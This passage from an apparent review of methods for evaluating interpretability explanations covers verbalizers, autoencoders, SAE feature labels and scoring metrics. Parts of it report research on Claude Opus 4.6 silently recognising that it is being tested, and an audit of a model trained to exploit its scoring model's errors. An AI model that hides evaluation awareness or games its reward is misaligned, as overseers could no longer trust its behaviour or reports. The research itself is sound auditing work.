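The objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their scores rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by fine-tuning both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from the input text alone. The prompt asked Opus what a language model must be "thinking about" where the text ends. After this first stage the score was already 0.3 to 0.4, about half its final value, although the verbalizer had only learned to imitate Opus's guesses from the text. A reconstructor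 copied from the subject model will probably also turn a text about Korean court history into something like the subject model's vector for that topic. An explanation can therefore get a good reconstruction score while describing little beyond the input.

The researchers also checked whether the two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

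False statements in the explanations are a bigger problem. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a specific source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage didn't mention. Such errors were common and didn't become rarer with further training. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. On average, deleting a true claim from an explanation damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. All these checks cover only claims about the input, because claims about the model's internal processing have no known answer to compare them with.

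The explanations are still useful as a source of hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began. The researchers therefore suspected that in some training examples, someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. They later found such examples, which are good evidence for the hypothesis whether or not the individual explanations were accurate.

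### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A verbalizer can answer questions using facts stored in its own weights. If it receives the vectors for a sentence about the United States and a question about the country's currency, it can identify the country and answer "dollar", even if the subject model never retrieved the dollar. Li and colleagues call information privileged when it can be obtained from a model's internal states but not through ordinary prompting. They tested whether Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), the method Pan and colleagues trained on LatentQA, convey privileged information.

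Li and colleagues began with six sets of facts that earlier papers had used to evaluate verbalizers, such as the currencies of countries and the sports of athletes. As a control, they gave an untrained copy of the model the original text and the question, but no vectors. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT averaged 0.64, Patchscopes 0.38 and the text-only control 0.64. With Ministral 8B, the figures were 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68. They also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the vectors, then gave an ordinary Llama only the reconstructed text. It also averaged 0.64. LIT may still have read some answers out of the vectors, but these tests can't show that, because a model can pass them from the text alone.

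The next test used facts that only the subject model had learned. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on biographies of fictional people, which the verbalizer had never seen. Each biography gave a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. One version of the biographies matched these attributes to the stereotype suggested by the person's name, a second shuffled them among the people, and a third used invented people and invented attributes. The table gives accuracy for Llama, averaged over the six attributes.

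| Attributes in the biographies | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| typical for the name | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The invented attributes are especially hard because the verbalizer would have to produce words it had never seen. The shuffled attributes are ordinary words, yet LIT hardly ever got them right. Most of the Patchscopes score on the shuffled attributes comes from sports and board games, where one guess per layer is often enough to get the answer by luck. When the verbalizers received vectors from the model trained on shuffled attributes, their answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones this model had learned. This is the study's clearest sign that verbalizers answer from their own associations.

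In a final experiment, the verbalizer had learned the invented facts but the subject model had not. LIT's accuracy should have been zero, but it ranged from 0.12 to 0.45 depending on the attribute. Lucky guesses probably account for part of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the invented vocabulary must still have come from the verbalizer.

The low scores on learned facts may not be due entirely to the verbalizer. A linear probe trained directly on the subject model's vectors for a version of the invented facts averaged only about 0.25, so the vectors may have contained little to read. Karvonen and colleagues make this point in their reply to the study. The original biographies were not public, so they built their own shuffled set of 100 people and tested their oracles on it. Accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training set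 in the open models, and reached 35% in Claude Haiku 3.5. Most attribute values were shared by only three to five people, so guessing would be correct roughly 3% to 5% of the time. Stereotypes can't explain these gains, and the input contained only a name, so the oracles must have read some of what the subject model had learned, although most of their answers were still wrong.

The secret words are similar evidence, since neither the prompt nor the oracle's own weights contained the answer. Bauer and colleagues compared the oracle directly with a text-only control. They asked both why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning and graded the answers out of 5. The original oracle scored 1.26 from the last token's vector and 2.10 from the vectors of the last 50 tokens. The second score is poor, but higher than Qwen3-8B's score from reading the full text.

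The question is more open for natural language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model given the full input would probably do well on all their quantitative evaluations of explanations. One of their main applications is detecting when Claude Opus 4.6 recognises that it is being tested but doesn't say so. They graded explanations from 50 tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any explanation mentioned a test. They counted more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion that it was being tested. The rate on real coding sessions was 4%.

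A verbalizer that recognised the benchmark by itself would produce the same pattern. One explanation reads "Consistent with swebench task format", which could reflect the subject model's recognition of the benchmark or the verbalizer's. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the rate, but this doesn't separate the two possibilities because it also changes the text. In a stronger experiment, researchers added or subtracted a direction associated with being tested in the subject model's activations, and the rate changed as expected on all six evaluations. The verbalizer can therefore detect such a representation when researchers add it, which makes it more plausible, but not certain, that the unmodified model had one.

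Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known errors in the model that scored its answers. Without access to the training data, auditing agents could identify this motive using an autoencoder, but not reliably using SAEs. The verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so it could have drawn on its own weights. Another autoencoder, trained at a later layer, produced explanations that did not mention the scoring model, which suggests that the vectors also mattered. An auditor can use the finding either way, since the weights came from the audited model, but it isn't a clean test of what one vector contained.

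### From one activation to a feature's label

Oracles and autoencoders usually describe what a model represents at particular tokens in one text, while a feature's label is a claim about every text. The invented feature from the previous section fires on leaking pipes and leaked secrets. At "leaked" in "a staff member leaked the memo to a reporter", a verbalizer might write "news story about a workplace, with a document as the likely object". This could describe the vector accurately but still be a bad label for the feature, because the vector is a sum of many features, and the news and the workplace probably belong to others. The description also omits the pipes and doesn't indicate how often the feature fires on something else.

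Collecting such descriptions from many tokens and summarising them would restore some of the missing range, but it would again require examples and would add the verbalizer's errors. A more direct option is to insert the feature's own direction instead of a complete activation vector. Karvonen and colleagues tried adding feature descriptions to their oracle's training, with mixed results.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a model for this task alone. They add a feature's decoder direction, the vector that the SAE adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active, to the last four tokens of a fixed prompt that ends with "The target concept is:". They freeze the layers up to the injection point so that the direction keeps its meaning there, and train the later layers to produce the feature's label from Neuronpedia. For each test feature, a judge model decides whether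 the new label agrees with Neuronpedia's.

The table shows agreement on 1,000 features from each SAE, chosen from across the SAE for their clear patterns and good reference labels. None were in the training set. An adapter is a linear map that translates directions from one model's layer into another's.

| Source of the features | Verbalizer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 16 | 27B model, no training | 1.2% |
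| | 27B model, 1,500 labels | 41.3% |
| | 27B model, 48,000 labels | 56.1% |
| A smaller SAE on the same layer | same 27B verbalizer | 65.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 9 | 4B model, 24,000 labels | 39.4% |
| | 27B verbalizer with adapter | 32.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 7 | 1B model, 24,000 labels | 14.7% |
| | 27B verbalizer with adapter | 17.4% |

The verbalizer clearly gets information from the direction, because it has no other clue about the feature and no input text to describe. It also transfers to a new SAE on the same layer without retraining, so a laboratory could label that SAE without running a corpus through the subject model. Features from late layers are harder to explain, with agreement of only 24.5% at layer 53 of the 27B model.

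These percentages apply to a minority of features, because training and testing used only those that passed a filter for coherent examples and specific, well-supported labels. Before training, Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features from another layer of the 27B model and found no coherent pattern in the top examples of 155. Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 of the other 45. In use, the verbalizer would also write fluent labels for features that fail the filter, and a reader couldn't tell the two groups apart from the labels alone. The judge is also lenient, accepting labels that are broader or narrower than the reference or strongly associated with it, so "liquids leaking" would probably pass as a match for "something getting out of where it should stay".

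Meng and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid the superficial explanations that come from reading top examples. But their training labels are summaries of top examples, so the verbalizer learns to predict what an example-based explainer would write and may miss the same things. The verbalizer also receives the feature's decoder direction but not the SAE's encoder weights, which determine when the feature fires. Even a perfect interpretation of the direction might not reveal how weak a match can still activate the feature.

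Sometimes the verbalizer's label is better than the reference label. Neuronpedia describes one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the verbalizer wrote "forever", the word with the strongest activation in every example Meng and colleagues inspected. An agreement score can't reflect this improvement, because it is calculated with Neuronpedia's label as the correct answer. Testing both labels on new text would show which better predicts where the feature fires.

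## Evidence from predicting activations on unseen text

Most evaluations of an explanation test how well a scorer can use it to predict where the component will be active in texts that the explainer was not given. The tests differ in what the scorer must predict and how the researchers choose the texts, and both choices can greatly change an explanation's score.

### Simulation

In simulation, the test that OpenAI used in 2023, the scorer reads the explanation and an excerpt and predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for every token. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions s and the true activations a, over all tokens t in the test:

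r = Σ(sₜ − s̄)(aₜ − ā) / √( Σ(sₜ − s̄)² · Σ(aₜ − ā)² )

Here s̄ and ā are averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relation.

Suppose the invented feature from the earlier sections, which fires on leaks of liquids and of secrets, has the label "liquids leaking". The test consists of two short excerpts, with one token per word:

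| | the | pipe | was | leaking | again | the | merger | news | got | out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Predicted | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.87, although the scorer missed one of the two active excerpts. On the first excerpt alone it would be 0.92, so the miss lowers the correlation by only 0.05. Strong activations dominate a correlation, so a label that covers only those can still score well. The score also doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions, so doubling them all would not change it.

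The choice of excerpts can add to this bias. Paulo and colleagues describe the usual test sample as a mix of the strongest excerpts and random ones, which keeps the score reasonably stable with only a few excerpts. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that simulation traditionally uses only activating excerpts. In that case, the only inactive tokens in the test are in the same excerpts as active ones, and an explanation's score does not fall if it also fits thousands of other texts on which the component is inactive.

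Some evidence from image models suggests that weaker activations matter. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each neuron of the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. The 100 images that activated a neuron most, 0.2% of the total, accounted for only 1.5% of its effect on average, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. These top images each mattered more than an average image, but there were too few of them to account for most of the neuron's effect. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a test on its top images would have missed the dogs. SAE features are inactive on most inputs, so these percentages probably don't apply to them.

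A simulation score also depends on the scorer. Feldhus and Kopf object that the scorer is an opaque model, so a high score may reflect how well the scorer guesses patterns more than the quality of the description. OpenAI used GPT-4 as both explainer and scorer. Oikarinen and Weng say the two should be different models, because if both misinterpret a term in the same way, the explanation will get a high score and mislead people.

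OpenAI's scores were still low. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, or one in 300, had an explanation that scored 0.8 or more. This result is from 2023 and covers neurons, many of which are polysemantic. Most later work is on SAE features, and much of it uses tests that need less compute.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that an explanation of an SAE feature should mainly separate the texts that activate the feature from those that don't. The feature is zero almost everywhere, so most of the variation in its activation is between zero and not zero. In their detection test, the scorer receives the explanation and five excerpts in random order, and answers 1 or 0 for each. The main comparisons use 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts per feature, with ten of the activating ones from each tenth of the feature's activation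 range. Sensitivity is the share of activating excerpts that the scorer accepts, and specificity is the share of non-activating excerpts that it rejects. With equal numbers of both, the score is their average, called balanced accuracy:

detection score = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

Fuzzing tests, at least roughly, whether the scorer can find the active tokens, which detection doesn't require. Each excerpt has marked tokens, which are active in some excerpts and inactive in others. The scorer answers 1 only if every marked token fits the explanation, and the score is again the share of correct answers. An explanation can do well on fuzzing by naming the right kind of token, even if it is wrong or vague about the context.

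The same explanation can therefore score well on one test and badly on the other. One explanation of a feature in Gemma 2 9B describes linking verbs in formal or descriptive text. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer accepted a marked "is". It scored 0.43 on detection, slightly worse than guessing, because many passages that don't activate the feature also contain a linking verb. Simulation tests position more strictly than fuzzing or detection does. An explanation about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, which required the scorer to predict which parts of the address activate the feature.

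Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation was 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, and 0.44 between detection and simulation. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test. Selecting the explanations with the best simulation scores will produce a rather different set from selecting by detection.

The main practical argument for the newer tests is cost. The table gives the estimates for scoring 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each.

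| Test | Tokens read per feature | With Llama 3.1 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens in one call | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper form of simulation requires the model's probabilities for the tokens in the prompt, which providers of the leading closed models did not offer. Using one of these models as the scorer therefore meant paying for the method in the last row. The prices are out of date, but the ratios between them depend mostly on the number of tokens.

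Detection and fuzzing scores also depend on the scorer. With Llama 3.1 8B as the scorer, the median was 0.70 on both tests. With the 70B model, it was 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. This comparison is somewhat doubtful because the medians and quartiles for the 8B model as a scorer are identical to those for the same model as an explainer, so one run may have supplied both sets of figures.

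The worked example in the detection prompt is also flawed. Its explanation describes words for American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". The sample answer marks a text about a tackle and a guard as matching, but not one about a defensive end. The two texts should get the same label, because both fit if the explanation covers all positions and neither fits if it covers only tight ends. A scorer that learns from this example learns to apply explanations inconsistently, although nobody has measured whether this affects the scores.

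### A good score for a rare feature

Suppose an explanation gets a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% on detection. Its balanced accuracy is 92.5%, well above the typical score for an SAE feature. Now suppose the feature fires on one text in 1,000, and someone uses the explanation to search 100,000 texts:

| | Feature fires | Feature is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer accepts the text | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
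| Scorer rejects the text | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 accepted texts, or 1.8%, activate the feature. In the test, with 100 texts of each kind, the scorer would have accepted 90 activating texts and five others, so 95% of its picks would have been right. The explanation and the scorer are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the share of texts that activate the feature. A share of one in 1,000 is not unusually low. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active in less than 0.1% of their dataset.

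For half of the accepted texts to activate the feature, the scorer could wrongly accept only 90 of the 99,900 silent texts, a specificity of 99.91%. A test with 100 silent texts is too small to establish that specificity. Even if the scorer rejects all 100, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, and at that rate only about 3% of the accepted texts would activate the feature.

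Sensitivity measures the exclusivity claim directly, and here 90% of activating texts fit the explanation. The 1.8% is the relevant figure for the input claim, that the feature fires when a text fits the explanation. A balanced accuracy of 92.5% is therefore compatible with an input claim that is almost always false. These results don't prove that the claim is false, though, because some of the 4,995 wrong picks may be the scorer's mistakes about texts that don't really fit.

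If a feature labelled "deception" has high sensitivity on a fair sample of its activations, an auditor who sees it fire can expect the text to concern deception. But an auditor who concludes that there is no deception because the feature did not fire is relying on the input claim (that text about deception makes the feature fire), which the usual detection score hardly tests.

Prediction scores provide no direct evidence for the output and role claims, because the tests never change a component's activation to see what happens.

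### Which silent texts to use

Random silent texts are easy to reject because they usually have nothing to do with the explanation. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) describes a feature that fires on the expression "under someone's belt", as in "three wins under their belt", but is labeled "belt". Suppose a perfect scorer tests this label using random silent texts, one in 1,000 of which mentions some other belt. Every activating text contains the word, so sensitivity is 100%. Specificity is 99.9%, and the label scores almost 1. If all the silent texts are instead about seat belts and leather belts, the scorer accepts them all, so specificity falls to zero and the score to 0.5, the same as guessing.

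Both scores are correct, but they test different things. Random texts test whether the label has anything to do with the feature, and similar texts test whether it is exact. Researchers can also use random texts to estimate how a label would perform on a whole corpus, if they have enough of them and correct for how rarely the feature fires. They can't use similar texts for this because those texts are far more common in the test than in the corpus. If a paper reports one score without describing the texts on which the feature doesn't fire, readers can't tell which of these it measured.

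Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random texts on which a feature doesn't fire make the test too easy. Such texts rarely contain the word a feature responds to, so they can't show whether it fires on that word everywhere or only in one context. They suggest using harder texts, taken from those that activate features with similar decoder directions but may not activate the feature being tested. They also cite work from 2024 in which many explanations failed to distinguish between such similar features. Their main results still use random non-activating texts, so the scores are better evidence that a label identifies the right topic than that it specifies exactly when the feature fires.

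When the score is plain accuracy, the proportions of activating and random texts in the test set also matter. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight evaluations for SAEs, includes a version of detection in which the judge lists the texts it expects to activate the feature. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the score as the accuracy over 14 windows of 21 tokens, of which ten are random, two are among the feature's strongest activations, and two are sampled in proportion to activation. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) says it follows the SAEBench defaults, but it lists two random texts and 12 activating ones.

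Take a label that covers only half of a feature's activating texts but never fits a silent one. It would get three different scores:

| Test set | Activating texts | Random texts | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 0.75 |
| SAEBench | 4 | 10 | 0.86 |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | 12 | 2 | 0.57 |

A score of 0.86 on the SAEBench mix is less impressive than it looks, partly because a judge that rejected every text would score 0.71. Scores from the three test sets are not comparable, even though the task is much the same in all three.

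SAEBench's results suggest that tests miss a real problem when their non-activating texts are easy to rule out. Its automated interpretability scores generally rose as the SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Meanwhile, a fault called absorption got worse for every SAE design, though only slightly for one. In absorption, a feature for a general concept fails to fire on some cases because a more specific feature fires instead. For example, a feature for words that start with S may fire on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%, even though the missed words fit the label. For a narrower concept, a handful of random texts will seldom include such exceptions, which is probably one reason why interpretability scores can rise while absorption gets worse.

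### Clarity, responsiveness and purity

FADE separates several ways in which a label can fail. Its clarity measure begins with the label alone. A language model writes texts that fit the label, and the subject model processes these and a random sample of ordinary texts. With a for the feature's activation on a text written to fit the label and b for its activation on a random text, the score is

clarity = | 2 · P(a > b) − 1 |

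where P is the share of all pairs in which the written text has the higher activation. If it is higher in 90% of pairs, clarity is 0.8. The absolute value gives credit to a neuron that consistently goes down when the concept is present. Anyone who implements the formula has to decide what to do with ties. If an SAE feature is zero on every text of both kinds, P is 0 and the formula as printed gives a perfect score of 1. Counting a tie as half a win avoids this.

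Clarity tests the input claim more directly than detection, because it starts with texts written to fit the label and measures whether the feature activates on them. The "belt" label scores poorly because a model asked for texts about belts will mostly write about clothing. But a high score only requires the feature to be more active on these texts than on random ones. Clarity does not measure what else activates the feature, and texts generated for the test tend to be obvious examples of the concept.

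The other two measures use natural texts, drawn from the feature's strongest activations and from lower activation levels. A language model reads the label and a text, but not the activation, and rates the concept as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2). The pipeline discards the texts rated 1. It calculates responsiveness with the same formula as clarity, where *a* now stands for texts rated 2 and *b* for texts rated 0.

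Purity uses the same ratings but concentrates on the top of the activation range. The pipeline sorts the texts from highest to lowest activation and moves a threshold down the list. At each threshold j, precision pⱼ is the share of texts above it that express the concept, and recall rⱼ is the share of all concept texts that are above it. Purity is the average precision:

purity = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) · pⱼ

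If the three texts that activate the feature most strongly are the only ones that express the concept, purity is 1. If three unrelated texts rank first and the three concept texts come next, precision is 1/4, 2/5 and 3/6 at the concept texts, and purity is 0.38. Purity therefore mainly supports the exclusivity claim, and mostly for strong activations. *FADE* describes another feature that reacts strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowers its purity.

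Ordering the texts at random would give a purity roughly equal to the share of concept texts in the sample, so a broad label that fits many texts gets a higher purity by chance. In one large set of ratings by GPT-4o, about 7.5% of the texts left after the discards were concept texts, so typical purities of 0.6 to 0.7 are far above chance.

Discarding the partial matches makes the measures simpler but also more lenient. In the same set of ratings, GPT-4o gave 24,766 texts a 1 and 19,716 a 2. More than half of the texts with any link to the label would therefore not affect the score, and the exact wording of a label matters most for these texts. The ratings are also uncertain. GPT-4o mini, which Puri and colleagues used as the rater in most of their experiments, gave the same rating on 79% of the texts that GPT-4o had rated 2 and 45% of those it had rated 1. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which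 describes features in a structured language instead of free text, uses the same measures and also drops the partial matches.

Both natural-text measures gave the "belt" label high scores despite its error. The sample presumably contained few texts about other belts, so the difficulty of finding similar texts that don't activate the feature applies here too. FADE's fourth measure, faithfulness, involves changing the feature's activation, so it belongs with interventions.

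### SAE features compared with neurons

Paulo and colleagues found that SAE features scored much higher than neurons. To make the neurons comparably sparse, they counted only the 32 or 256 most active ones on each token. The table gives median scores.

| Components | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
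| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE with 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The explanations of Llama's neurons scored hardly better than random explanations, which scored 0.51 on Gemma's features. The choice of prompt or explainer moved the median by a few hundredths at most in the same study, too little to explain the gap between SAE features and neurons. However, the test may suit SAE features better because they are exactly zero on most tokens, which naturally separates active tokens from inactive ones. For neurons, the researchers had to impose a cut-off.

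FADE's results are more mixed. Puri and colleagues tested 1,000 random components per condition from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, using labels from their own pipeline. The table shows the averages.

| Components | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| SAE with 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| SAE with 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The smaller SAE scores higher than the neurons on responsiveness and purity, though by much less than in the detection test, and lower on clarity. The larger SAE does worse than the smaller one on all three measures, whereas Paulo and colleagues and SAEBench both found that larger SAEs scored higher. The studies used different models and pipelines, so this disagreement may have several causes. Puri and colleagues suggest that a larger SAE splits concepts more finely, which makes it harder for the explainer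 to find the exact wording. This fits both sets of results, because a slightly wrong label can still be enough to tell texts that activate a narrow feature from random ones, but new texts that a model writes from that label will often fail to activate the feature.

All these comparisons measure the component and its explanation together. A low score may mean that the feature follows no clear pattern or that the explainer failed to describe it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) notes that how a pipeline writes explanations can also influence the scores. The paper proposes testing the feature's activating texts directly, for example by checking whether a scorer can pick out an intruder placed among them. Such a test could show that a feature is coherent, but not that any particular label is correct.

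### Several meanings behind one score

A feature can respond to two unrelated things while its label mentions only one. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, but on only about 0.01% of tokens. If the test texts are chosen at random, probably none will mention either. The label "Socrates" then gets perfect accuracy, because the scorer correctly predicts that the feature won't fire on any of them.

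This is a thought experiment, and the main tests avoid its extreme form by including activating texts, but a milder form remains possible. If half of a feature's activating texts are about Socrates and half are about Los Angeles, the label "Socrates" has a sensitivity of 50%. With perfect specificity, it scores 0.75 on detection, which is about the median for the features of Gemma 2 9B. Many of those labels may have different weaknesses, such as moderate errors on both activating and non-activating texts, but the score alone doesn't rule out that a typical label omits half of what its feature responds to. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately would distinguish these cases.

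FADE provides some evidence that explanations of real components can score well even when the components also respond to unrelated text. Puri and colleagues examined neurons in Llama 3.1 8B whose explanations Choi and colleagues had published in 2024. Many had high simulation scores but low purity. The 10% with the best simulation scores were only marginally better than the full sample on clarity and responsiveness, and their purity was worse. Selecting explanations by simulation score therefore did not help remove neurons that activate strongly on unrelated text. Choi and colleagues had trained their explainer on descriptions that scored well in simulation, so the effect may be smaller in other pipelines.

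Zhang and Wang also report experiments on more than 600 SAEs. They rank features by dominance, which is a feature's share of the total activation on a token, averaged over many tokens. For each sampled feature, a model writes an explanation from the 20 texts that activate the feature most strongly. A judge uses the explanation to try to put three other texts, with high, medium and low activation, in order. Guessing would succeed one time in six. The judge got the order right in 61.8% of cases for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. Zhang and Wang conclude from this that the features which contribute most to the model's computation are less likely to have a single meaning.

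The difference is statistically clear but small. The dominant features did worse in only 65.2% of the SAEs, and two of the seven SAE designs showed no significant difference. More importantly, a wrongly predicted order doesn't show that a feature has a second meaning. A feature may respond only to Socrates but fire more strongly on some mentions than on others for reasons no short label would include. Zhang and Wang acknowledge in an appendix that their score doesn't directly test whether a feature has one meaning.

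Most of the experiments used Mistral 7B, a small model, as both explainer and judge. The researchers repeated the test on six SAEs with GPT-5.6 Sol as the explainer, the judge or both, and the dominant features still did worse on average in every combination. This makes it less likely that a weak judge caused the result. But these six SAEs are not typical. With the original models, the difference on them was 11.3 percentage points, about five times the average.

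The evidence that ordinary tests miss the problem is weaker still. Zhang and Wang applied a yes-or-no test to the same features in two SAEs, and the dominant features did no worse than the others. They had chosen these two SAEs because the ranking test showed a difference between the groups, of 11.8 points in one and 9.5 in the other. Cases selected for a large difference on one noisy test will tend to show a smaller difference on a second test, even if both tests work equally well. A comparison on randomly chosen SAEs would be more convincing, particularly if someone also read the activating texts to check whether the dominant features have several meanings.

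## Evidence from known answers and from baselines that should fail

A detection score of 0.75 is hard to interpret for a real feature, because nobody knows the correct description or whether a short one exists. Researchers can instead test explainers on functions they wrote themselves, and test metrics on labels they deliberately damaged. They can also run the pipeline on something that should not contain meaningful features, such as an untrained model, and see whether the scores fall.

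### Functions with a known description

In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built more than 2,000 small functions that stand in for parts of a network. An explainer has to describe what each function does by running it on inputs it chooses, without seeing the code. About 1,000 functions are numeric, such as ax + b, and another 1,000 change strings, for example by reversing them. The rest work on words. Of these, 140 imitate a neuron that responds to a single concept, such as plants and botany, and 60 imitate a polysemantic neuron that responds to either of two concepts.

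The language model Vicuna-13B implements the imitation neurons. The researchers instruct it to answer 1 if a word is associated with the concept and 0 if not, and take as the neuron's activation

s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

where p₀ and p₁ are the model's probabilities for the two answers. The activation averaged 0.85 on words that people had listed for the right concept and 0.08 on words listed for other concepts, so the neurons mostly do what their known description says.

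Many functions also contain a complication. One returns a country's capital unless the country is in Asia, and some numeric functions return noise on part of their range.

Schwettmann and colleagues grade an explanation of a numeric function by the code the explainer writes for it. They count the code as a success if its mean squared error is less than a tenth of the function's mean square. To grade a description in words, they give it to a second model along with three input-output pairs, and the model has to pick the pair the function produced. The other two pairs come from random functions of the same type, which makes this test rather easy. The description "gives a country's capital" is enough to pick "Germany, Berlin", even if it omits the exception for Asia.

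The best explainer, an agent that chose its own inputs, beat methods that describe a fixed set of examples, but it still failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. The descriptions tended to capture a function's overall behaviour and miss local details. These results are for 2023 language models, and current ones would probably do better. But the benchmark is easier in one respect than explaining real neurons, because every function in it has a short correct description, and many real neurons may not.

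### Metrics that miss a wrong label

For a real component, researchers can create test data from the explanation. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) does this for vision models by having an image generator draw pictures from the explanation, much like the steering test described earlier. *LINE* (2026), a later method for explaining vision neurons, also generates pictures of concepts, which may give it an advantage on this test over methods that use only photographs.

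*CoSy* has two scores. One is the AUC, the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a random photograph does. The other is the difference in average activation between the generated pictures and the random photographs. Both test the input claim, like FADE's clarity measure for text, and both can be high for a label that is too narrow. If a neuron responds to all pets and its label is "dogs", every picture of a dog will activate it, and few random photographs will.

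*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) checks 18 metrics for errors of this kind. In its introductory example, a neuron fires on pets, and the test set has two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The paper defines recall as the share of active images that fit the label, and precision as the share of images fitting the label that activate the neuron. (FADE's purity measure reverses these definitions.) "Pet" and "animal" both have perfect recall, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" all have perfect precision, so neither metric alone identifies "pet" as the correct label.

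Their two sanity checks generalise this. The Missing Labels Test starts from a correct set of labels and deletes each with probability one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds wrong labels, which imitates one that is too broad. A reliable metric's score should drop clearly in both tests.

An invented example shows why some metrics don't. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images show pets, and a neuron's activation is 1 on those images and 0 on the rest.

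| Metric | Correct labels | Half the labels missing | 100 wrong labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 1 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| Difference in average activation | 1 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy, as in detection | 1 | 0.75 | 0.995 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

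IoU is the number of images that are both active and labelled, divided by the number that are active, labelled or both. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The AUC and the average difference barely change when labels are missing, because 9,900 silent images far outnumber the 50 unlabelled pets. Adding wrong labels has little effect on balanced accuracy, since 100 wrong labels are only 1% of the silent images.

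Oikarinen and colleagues found that five of the 18 metrics passed both tests: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall and both of CoSy's scores were among those that failed. Metrics computed on a mix of the strongest examples and a few random ones, as in OpenAI's and Anthropic's work, also failed, probably because random examples are as easy to reject here as they are in detection. Correlation is therefore a sound choice only if the sample is sound too. Passing both tests is a minimum requirement and doesn't prove that a metric is good in other ways.

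### Features from an untrained model

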